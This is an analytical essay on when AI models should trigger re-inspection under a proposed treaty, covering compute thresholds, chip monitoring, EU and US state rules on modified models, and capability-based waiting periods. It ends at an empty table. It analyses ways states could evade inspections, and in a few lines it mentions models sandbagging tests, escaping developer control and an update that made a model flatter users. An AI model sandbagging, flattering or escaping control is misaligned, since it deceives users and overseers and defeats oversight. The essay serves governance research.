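Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. The approach looks like one of the more practical ideas, since it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. But one group of 128 H100s could still complete 10^23 FLOP of post-training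 in about nine days.

### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so the same amount of training computation produces a more capable model each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the gain at roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. The highest figure comes from MIRI's own Technical Governance Team. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least computation any model had used to reach each of several capability levels. The weighted average was a 60-fold fall per year, but the median was only 16-fold, so the result depends heavily on how one combines the levels.

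At a constant rate, it is easy to work out how long after DeepSeek-R1's release developers could match it without crossing the draft's limits.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Match DeepSeek-R1 below 10^24 FLOP (no ban) | Match it below 10^22 FLOP (no report) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 months | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 6 months | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 4 months | 1.5 years |

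Even at the slowest of these rates, training an equally capable model would have taken less compute than the ban's threshold by spring 2026. The lower limit may last longer than the table implies, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but increases it a thousandfold at 10^25. If most progress is of this kind, small runs gain less than the headline estimates suggest.

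A fixed number also goes out of date because the largest runs keep growing. The compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 10^23 FLOP of post-training is a thousandth of the original compute. If post-training grows along with training compute, the trigger will cover a growing number of routine updates at the biggest developers while excluding increasingly capable models from small runs.

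Separately, the price of using AI is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of a model's output, at a given level of performance, may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 each year. This doesn't change how much a developer can achieve with 10^23 FLOP of training, but it makes it cheaper to run an existing model for longer, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

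The draft tries to keep its compute limits from becoming outdated, in part by banning most research into better training algorithms and allowing only approved techniques in monitored runs. The limits in a re-inspection treaty that did not restrict this research would become outdated faster.

The draft also lets the Technical Body's director change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Either country, if it had a model just under the old limit, could therefore wait a month and block the new limit. A treaty could avoid this with a limit that fell automatically, say to a third of its value each year, unless both sides agreed to keep it. A trigger of 10^23 would then reach 10^22 in about two years.

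### Where enforcement fails first

Lowering a limit to keep up with better algorithms makes it harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden facilities. They expect the third task to fail first and the other two to remain manageable. Inspectors can watch each known chip and, as a last resort, shut down the whole facility, and a handful of companies control the key steps in making new chips.

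The main clue to a hidden data centre is its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. They think that if a state actively concealed its facilities, inspectors could not rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

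Sales records help investigators trace chips, but they are not enough. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They caution that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

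The agencies would have to do much better to enforce the MIRI draft. A hidden facility with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. The 100 chips in a container would need about four months, but they could reach the post-training limit in 12 days. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring states to house every cluster of more than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but MIRI's Technical Governance Team concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters that small.

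Other proposals set higher limits that would be easier to police. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's proposal to 10^27 in two others. A facility with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27, so a state that wanted to get there sooner would have to build a much larger facility, which would be easier to see. However, the higher limit would also let developers legally train far more capable models. One of the two proposals with the 10^27 limit, by Miotti and colleagues, also requires a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, whatever its FLOP count.

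A hidden facility would be especially useful for getting around re-inspection. Pretraining a new model in secret takes a great deal of computation, but a state that already has an inspected model only needs to copy its weights to the hidden site and continue training there. No compute trigger would work, because nobody would report the run. Inspectors might catch the change later if the state moved the altered model to a declared data centre and the inspectors compared its weights with the copy they had examined.

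## When a modified model counts as new in EU and US state rules

No treaty limits AI training yet, but legislators have already decided what a company must do when it changes a model. The European Union, California and New York all use training computation in their rules, as MIRI's draft treaty does, yet treat the same change differently.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act has no test for when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the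 EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### One model from pretraining onward

The Commission concedes that distillation, rounding of weights and merging of weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it reads the word "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run. Anything the provider then does to the model, or pays someone else to do, is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. Even a year of reinforcement learning that doubled its test scores would not make it a new model. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the exception is another large pretraining run, which would create a new model.

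The European Commission first proposed a stricter rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published that April, separated "distinct models" from "model versions". For models with systemic risk, it set the threshold for a distinct model at a third of 10^25 FLOP of additional compute, or about 3 × 10^24, even when the original developer made the change. A developer that had trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have crossed that threshold by adding about 1 per cent more compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the proposal with the final text and notes that the final compute threshold applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model.

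The final version also gives developers a reason to keep updating an old model rather than release a new one. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission extends this grace period to the model's whole lifecycle. A developer that kept improving a model from July 2025 would have two years to prepare, while one that released a newly pretrained model in September 2025 had to comply immediately. The Soviet Union had a similar incentive when it called the SS-25 a modernised SS-13.

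The guidelines also do not make entirely clear when a pretraining run counts as new. A developer can start a run from an existing model's weights instead of random numbers, then train on trillions more text fragments. The Commission counts the earlier training toward the new total but does not say whether the run begins a new lifecycle. A state that wanted to avoid re-inspection could start every run this way and call it further development.

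### The one-third rule for outsiders

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

If a model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, another developer that modifies it using more than 10^26 FLOP becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce that risk. The original developer could use the same amount of compute on the same data, and even arrive at identical weights, without creating a new model.

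The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when a model has more weights. A third of the original compute therefore corresponds to roughly a third of the original data, whatever the model's size. For a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 3.3 trillion new tokens. The Commission wanted to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models.

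The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes it as forward-looking. It expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, which is plausible, but it doesn't follow that smaller modifications change a model only slightly.

If an outsider does not know the original training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for the rest. For the model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold becomes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of its usual level. In the EU, one company's secrecy can therefore cost another company money. The fallback would work better in a treaty, because the state that withheld the figure would itself face more inspections.

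The one-third rule does not appear to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and adds that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the models, has since answered further questions about modified models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office still relies mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these fail.

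### Which computation counts

The guidelines are more detailed than MIRI's draft about which computation counts toward the training total. Providers of models with systemic risk must count the computation used to generate private training data, including data they later discard, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The same logic would seem to cover the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which the MIRI draft does not address. When a developer merges several sets of weights, the training behind each set counts, so training fifteen branches and averaging them would not hide any of the computation.

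The Commission treats distillation more leniently, leaving the computation used to train the teacher out of the student's total. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student, including the computation for generating the teacher's answers, and the teacher itself took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The student is below the 10^25 threshold, so it is not presumed to pose systemic risk, however much it has learned. The Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, but only after someone notices them.

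Providers are also allowed an error of up to 30 per cent of the figure they report. That tolerance is reasonable for deciding which companies have to file documents, but it is large for a ratio between two estimates. If a developer overstated the original training and understated the modification, both by the maximum, a modification of about 62 per cent would appear to be 33 per cent. Treaty inspectors would need better records of chip use, or a threshold low enough to allow for the error.

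### Moving weights between a state's own organisations

Treating the original provider differently from outsiders makes sense for the EU's purpose, which is to decide who is responsible for a model. The original provider already has duties throughout the model's lifecycle, so the public loses little when the provider's own changes don't create a new model. The guidelines only need to establish when someone else becomes responsible too. Under an inspection treaty, the declaring state would be responsible in every case, and the parties would need to know when inspectors should return.

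If a treaty copied the EU rule, a state could determine whether a modified model counted as new by choosing which organisation modified it. Suppose inspectors have examined a model that Laboratory A trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the state wants to add another 2.4 × 10^26. If Laboratory B does this in a single run, the model counts as new because the addition is 80 per cent of the original compute. If Laboratory A does it, or Laboratory B does it on A's behalf, it counts as the same model. The state could also pass the weights through three laboratories that each add 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Each addition is less than a third of the original, and the guidelines have no explicit rule for adding up modifications by successive organisations. Cumulative counting would close this gap.

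The state could also use the rule to escape restrictions that inspectors had placed on Laboratory A's model. If those restrictions did not extend to new models, the state could send the weights to Laboratory B and have it modify the model using just over 10^26 FLOP, so that it counted as new.

The Commission has a partial safeguard because it decides case by case who made a modification and treats control of the weights as an important factor. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, for instance, the developer usually keeps the weights. Contracts and commercial rivalry help to establish which company has control. But a government can reassign the weights from one institute to another by order, and both institutes would support whichever account of the transfer the government preferred.

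### When a developer must update its report

The EU addresses separately when a model needs to be reviewed again. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it gives the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable.

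The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The chapter's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (called dispositions earlier) or what it has access to. Further post-training, new tools or more computation while the model is answering can cause such a change. Other examples are a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model, and a better testing method that casts doubt on the earlier results.

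A developer that deliberately changes a model it sells must finish a full new risk assessment and update the report before the changed version goes on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable" time to do this after learning of the problem. The AI Office gets access to each update within five business days after the developer confirms it, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one.

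A model can therefore remain the same model under the guidelines and still need a complete reassessment. This reassessment requirement suits inspections better than the one-third rule because it covers new scaffolds and changes in disposition, which are not reflected in a count of training FLOP.

The chapter's weakness is that the developer decides what is material. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how this could go wrong. It made the model flatter users far more than before, which is a change in propensities under the chapter. But OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, so before release the company might honestly have seen no grounds to update its model report. The duty to do so would then have arisen only once users had the new version.

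Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which would eventually catch a change they had overlooked. They can skip this if the model has not changed, if it qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with a reference model, or if they will release a more capable one within a month. Between reports, they run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a set amount of time or training compute.

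The AI Act has another test, "substantial modification", for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and medicine. It compares the changed system with a baseline, the version that passed the original assessment. As of June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this test, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A first treaty inspection would create a similar baseline for general-purpose systems, which CERRE notes mostly lack one because nobody assessed them for a defined purpose at the start.

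CERRE also describes a hypothetical hospital where one program scores the risk of an operation and two others use that score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier retrains the first program on newer patients, and its accuracy improves. The other two now receive scores outside the range they were tested on, so they may perform worse even though they haven't changed. Developers already use some AI models to grade or monitor others, so a harmless-looking update to one model could invalidate the inspection of several.

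### California and New York

California uses training computation only to decide which models its law covers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model pretrained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP therefore comes under the law once its developer has used more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it.

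Frontier model developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The legislature did not define "substantially modified", but large developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. They must follow this framework and, if they materially change it, publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days.

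One company could therefore count any noticeable gain in hacking ability as a substantial modification, while another counted only a new pretraining run. Both would seem to comply as long as each applied its own criteria faithfully. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish criteria. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about risk, though a lenient definition would not count as a false statement.

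The duty to publish arises when a developer makes a model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not trigger it. But large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The state therefore gets regular reports whether or not anyone considers the model new.

It is less clear how these laws treat companies that modify someone else's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. Read literally, this excludes nearly every company that fine-tunes another developer's model. New York's law has the same definition, yet Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises companies that materially modify frontier models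 to check whether it covers them.

New York initially went further than California on distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. The MIRI team estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million. At that rate, a distilled model could have come under the law at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the main threshold.

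That provision also had gaps. It defined distillation as supervised learning that trains a smaller model (the student) to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to a larger one (the teacher). A developer could have avoided this definition by making the student as large as the teacher, or by using the teacher to grade the student's attempts in reinforcement learning, which is arguably not supervised learning. It could also have passed on only one dangerous skill, so that the two models were not similar overall. As training became cheaper, increasingly capable students would have cost less than $5 million.

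New York soon dropped the provision. Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the earlier article and adopted California's approach, including the rule that large developers set their own criteria for a substantial modification. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model as California does and leaves out distilled models.

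New York may find it easier than California to tighten its rules. Cooley notes that New York's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements, while California gave its agency no comparable power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them.

The table applies the rules to four changes to a model originally trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that the companies have signed the EU code and that the New York law is in effect.

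| Change | New model under the EU guidelines? | Report under the EU code? | Report in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds 10^26 FLOP of post-training | No | Yes, if the model changes materially | Depends on the developer's criteria |
| Another company adds slightly more than 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes, as the new provider | Probably, on release |
| The developer adds new tools without training | No | Yes, if the model changes materially | Depends on the developer's criteria |
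| Another company distils a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes, as a separate model with basic duties | No, unless the Commission designates it | No |

### What a treaty could borrow

The most useful idea in these rules is that a modified model can count as the same model and still need another inspection. Negotiators could leave "generation" undefined and agree on a list of events that require the declaring state to update its file and allow the inspecting state to return. The EU code already has such a list. It also requires developers to state in each Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. In a treaty, the two states could agree on these conditions at the first inspection, before either knew which side a dispute would favour. A condition might be that the model passes a particular hacking test, or that the developer lets it change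 its own training code without supervision.

A treaty could borrow from the American laws to handle transfers. Under New York's original text, anyone who received full rights in a frontier model took on the previous developer's duties. California's law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. A treaty could use the same definition of control to add up training, and all the laboratories a government controls would then count as one developer.

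Words such as "material" and "substantial" would be harder to use in a treaty. They work in the EU and California because someone can overrule the developer. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and have a model withdrawn from the market, and California's attorney general can sue. Two states in a treaty have no such authority above them, and in the SS-25 dispute even a precise percentage did not produce agreement. If a declaring state wrote its own criteria for a substantial modification, as Californian companies do, the inspecting state would need the right to reject them before they took effect.

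The treaty would also need a rule for when the two sides disagree. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the company, much as START I put it on the owner of a large bomber. A company can argue that its model does not belong in that class, but it keeps all the duties until the Commission agrees. It must then notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. A treaty could borrow this last duty as well, requiring a state that had persuaded inspectors its update was minor to report any substantial change in the facts it had relied on.

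## Capability increases as the trigger: the 2026 waiting-period proposals

The EU code and the American laws let developers judge when a change in capability is "material" or "substantial". A treaty could instead require the change to be measured and set the size that triggers action. The nearest thing to such a rule is a waiting period for new models, which Dario Amodei, head of the leading AI developer Anthropic, proposed in November 2026. He did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for American AI legislation.

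Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, before it can run without human involvement. He suggests that a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" should not help improve future frontier models for a set time (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

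Anthropic will try a shorter waiting period itself. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use that model in research on making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei said the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

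The proposal is for one country's law and the trial is voluntary, so neither gives foreign inspectors any rights. A treaty could still borrow the design. A model would count as new if its capability increased enough, and inspectors would examine it before the developer used it.

### What "significantly" could mean

Amodei's passage does not quantify "significantly". An American agency could decide what it means case by case, but two rival states would have to agree on the meaning in advance.

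A treaty could treat every improvement as significant. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a "lag" of X months, which takes one of two forms. Developers may do AI research only with models at least X months old, or only with models no more capable than those they had trained X months ago. The age rule needs no capability tests, but it does need a date from which to count a model's age, and it is unclear which date applies to a model pretrained last year and fine-tuned yesterday. The capability rule avoids that problem and needs no threshold for how large an improvement must be. However, test scores vary from one run to the next, so an unchanged model would sometimes appear to have improved.

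The same post describes a "freeze", which sets a fixed level of capability above which no model may do AI research. A freeze has no baseline, so a developer can't get around it through a series of small increases. It also suits dangers that begin at a certain level of skill. METR, an American testing group, includes a level of this kind for hacking in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which it wrote to illustrate compliance with the EU code and does not present as an ideal policy. A model reaches that level by solving, half the time, challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. A model that improved from seven and a half hours to eight and a half would reach it, while one that improved from one hour to seven would not. Inspectors would surely want to examine the second model too, so a treaty would need a trigger for large increases as well as for fixed levels.

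Anthropic's phrase "advances the frontier" raises a different problem, because it could refer to the company's own best model or to the best in the world. If a treaty used the world's best model as its baseline, a state 10 points behind on a capability index could gain 9 points without an inspection. Nearly all inspections would then fall on the leading state, which would probably not agree to such a treaty. Comparing each state's new models with its own previously inspected ones would treat both states alike.

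### When developers test again

Developers faced this question before governments did, and their first answers were based on computation. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a run that uses the same FLOP as its predecessor but methods twice as efficient has twice the effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set the threshold at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

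If raw computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases would then occur about every three, six and eight months. This spread suggests the companies were relying mostly on judgement.

Anthropic used its tests to track which of a series of levels a model had reached. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it could not put the protections for the next level in place before a model reached it. It therefore had to test often enough that no model moved up a level between tests. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, provides for Risk Reports and outside reviews of them. According to Anthropic's log of changes, a trust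 that helps choose the company's directors has also been able to request such a review since April, so the request need not come from management.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a capability trigger for future laws in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would have to publish a new system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, when it released a model "materially more capable" than any it had deployed before. Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research would be compared separately, so a jump in one area would count even if the average stayed flat. Releasing an equally capable model with materially weaker safeguards would also require a new card.

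Under this wording, each deployed model raises the baseline, so a developer could release a long series of slightly better models without ever needing a card. A treaty should avoid this weakness. Anthropic's framework limits it by also requiring a report on all deployed models at least every six months.

The EU code requires lighter tests between full assessments. In METR's example framework, a hypothetical developer runs these tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or opening it to more teams. Treaty inspectors could similarly use frequent, cheap tests to decide when an expensive visit is necessary.

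Anthropic's current policy also has a trigger based on the speed of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions: capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, read her colleagues' investigation of the company as evidence that Anthropic had already met it.

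*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of two lies inside that interval, so an investigation might not settle whether it had been met. A treaty with such a trigger would have to specify whether the best estimate, the lower end or the upper end counts. Using the upper end would favour inspection. It would also give the declaring state a reason to supply better data, since a narrower interval could help it avoid an inspection.

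### Measuring an increase

METR's estimate drew partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). Epoch AI then finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results. Because benchmarks overlap, it can compare two models that were not tested on all the same benchmarks.

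Suppose s is 0.1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one 5 points more capable scores 62 per cent. A model 30 points above the difficulty scores 95 per cent, and one 5 points more capable than that scores only 97 per cent. The same increase is much harder to detect on an easy benchmark than on a hard one, so inspectors would have to keep adding harder tests.

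Epoch AI originally set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 150. A 5-point increase is a quarter of that difference. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 5 points about every four months.

A 5-point trigger would leave little room for measurement error. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 2.8 points. A model that had not improved would appear to meet the trigger about 4 per cent of the time, and one that had improved by 8 points would appear to fall short of it about one time in seven. Running the same tests on both models under the same conditions would cancel some of the error, which is another reason for inspectors to keep a working copy of the baseline model.

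METR's unit, the time horizon, is easier to picture. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. In November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so a trigger set at one doubling would lead to inspections about as often as one set at 5 points on Epoch AI's index.

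Time horizon estimates are uncertain too. METR's first estimate for GPT-5, in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about one hour to four and a half hours. The ends of that interval are about two doublings apart, which is about seven months of progress at the rate METR reported in 2026. METR has also found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

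Nobody knows how much a given doubling of the time horizon matters, either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to that point. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at these companies. Inspectors could hardly use that measure, because most of the evidence would come from the inspected company's own staff.

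A trigger based on measured ability has a clear advantage over a fixed amount of computation because it adjusts to the pace of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of time horizons. If states slowed the build-up of chips by that much, inspections would become half as frequent without new negotiation. The model assumes that better algorithms depend on computation for experiments, which rules out a rapid acceleration from software alone. If that assumption is wrong, progress could stay fast despite the slowdown in chips, in which case inspections would remain frequent.

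### The choice of baseline

Suppose a treaty requires re-inspection after a gain of 5 points, and a state improves an inspected model four times by 4 points.

| Model | Score | Gain over predecessor | Gain over last inspected model | Inspected under the second comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | – | – | Already inspected |
| First update | 154 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Second update | 158 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
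| Third update | 162 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Fourth update | 166 | 4 | 8 | Yes |

If inspectors compare each model with its predecessor, they never return, even though the last model is 16 points above the one they examined, or nearly 14 months of progress at 14 points a year. If they compare each model with the last one they inspected, they return for the second and fourth updates. The state can still use a model up to 5 points better than the last one inspected, so negotiators should set the threshold at the largest unexamined gain they are willing to accept.

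The most detailed waiting-period proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), uses a baseline of the second type. It would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in the family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Each checkpoint in the family would then need its own waiting period, starting when the developer registered that checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A minimum capability level would exclude harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claimed a family was exempt would be penalized.

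The family rule works like START I's rule on mobile launchers, under which one launch reclassified a whole type of missile. Without the family rule, a state could submit a weak model for testing and use a strong one from the same family.

States with several lines of models would need a further rule. Suppose inspectors have examined a strong model that scores 160 and a weak one that scores 140, and the state then improves the weak one to 155. The improved model scores 15 points above its ancestor but 5 below the best inspected model. If the treaty covers only what a state's AI can do, inspectors could reasonably let this improvement pass, as long as the model is also weaker in each dangerous field. Under a treaty that covers disposition, they should compare the model with its ancestor, because inspecting the strong model reveals little about how an unrelated one behaves.

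### Staying below the threshold

A state that wanted to avoid inspections would try to influence which tests counted. An average over many benchmarks can rise by 2 points while hacking ability rises by 15, so the state would argue for a broad average with few hacking tasks. The treaty could counter this by letting the inspecting state choose some of the tests and keep them secret until the day of testing. Passing the threshold in any dangerous field would then trigger an inspection. But testing more fields produces more false alarms. If an unchanged model has a 4 per cent chance of passing the threshold in each of ten fields, and the errors are independent, it will pass in at least one about a third of the time. A second round of tests in the suspicious field would rule out most of these false alarms before inspectors travelled. The treaty would also have to specify the scaffold used in the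 tests.

Sandbagging, whether by the model itself or because its developer trained it to, could also keep a score below the threshold.

Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before the model exists, which was MIRI's main reason for limiting computation instead. A waiting period partly answers this objection because it restricts the use of a model after training. Testing the model before use is early enough if the danger comes from using it, but not if thieves might steal the weights or the model might escape its developer's control during the tests. Testing checkpoints during training would give some warning, though capabilities could still jump sharply between two checkpoints.

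The proposal by annawang has developers submit checkpoints throughout training and lets training continue during each wait. Stopping training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. It would also let better algorithms accumulate unused, which could cause a larger jump in capability later. These seem like good reasons to let training continue, but the developer could have a much stronger model by the time inspectors finished with the first, and that model would need its own wait.

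A ban on use is also hard to check. As with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, examining the weights would not show whether a state had complied, so inspectors would need records of what the model did during the waiting period. It is also unclear which uses would be forbidden. Generating training data for a successor and grading its attempts surely improve it, but a state could describe much of this work as safety research.

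An amendment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would make some of the testing public. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no model should help build its successor until it has been available to the public for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company does not trust a model with the public, it should not trust the model with the company's own research. Under a treaty, the other state could then test the released model like any customer, without entering a data centre.

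That would help inspectors, but Patel accepts that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research, which is the ability the waiting period is meant to control. He would also let Anthropic use its model Mythos internally if another model, Fable, had been available to the public. The parties would therefore have to agree when two differently named versions are similar enough to count as one.

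### How much time a wait would gain

Amodei hoped in an earlier essay that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. Forecasters expect much less from the waiting period alone. Lifland's estimates come from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the latest version of that model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their figures and Lifland's are not independent.

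| Length of wait | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
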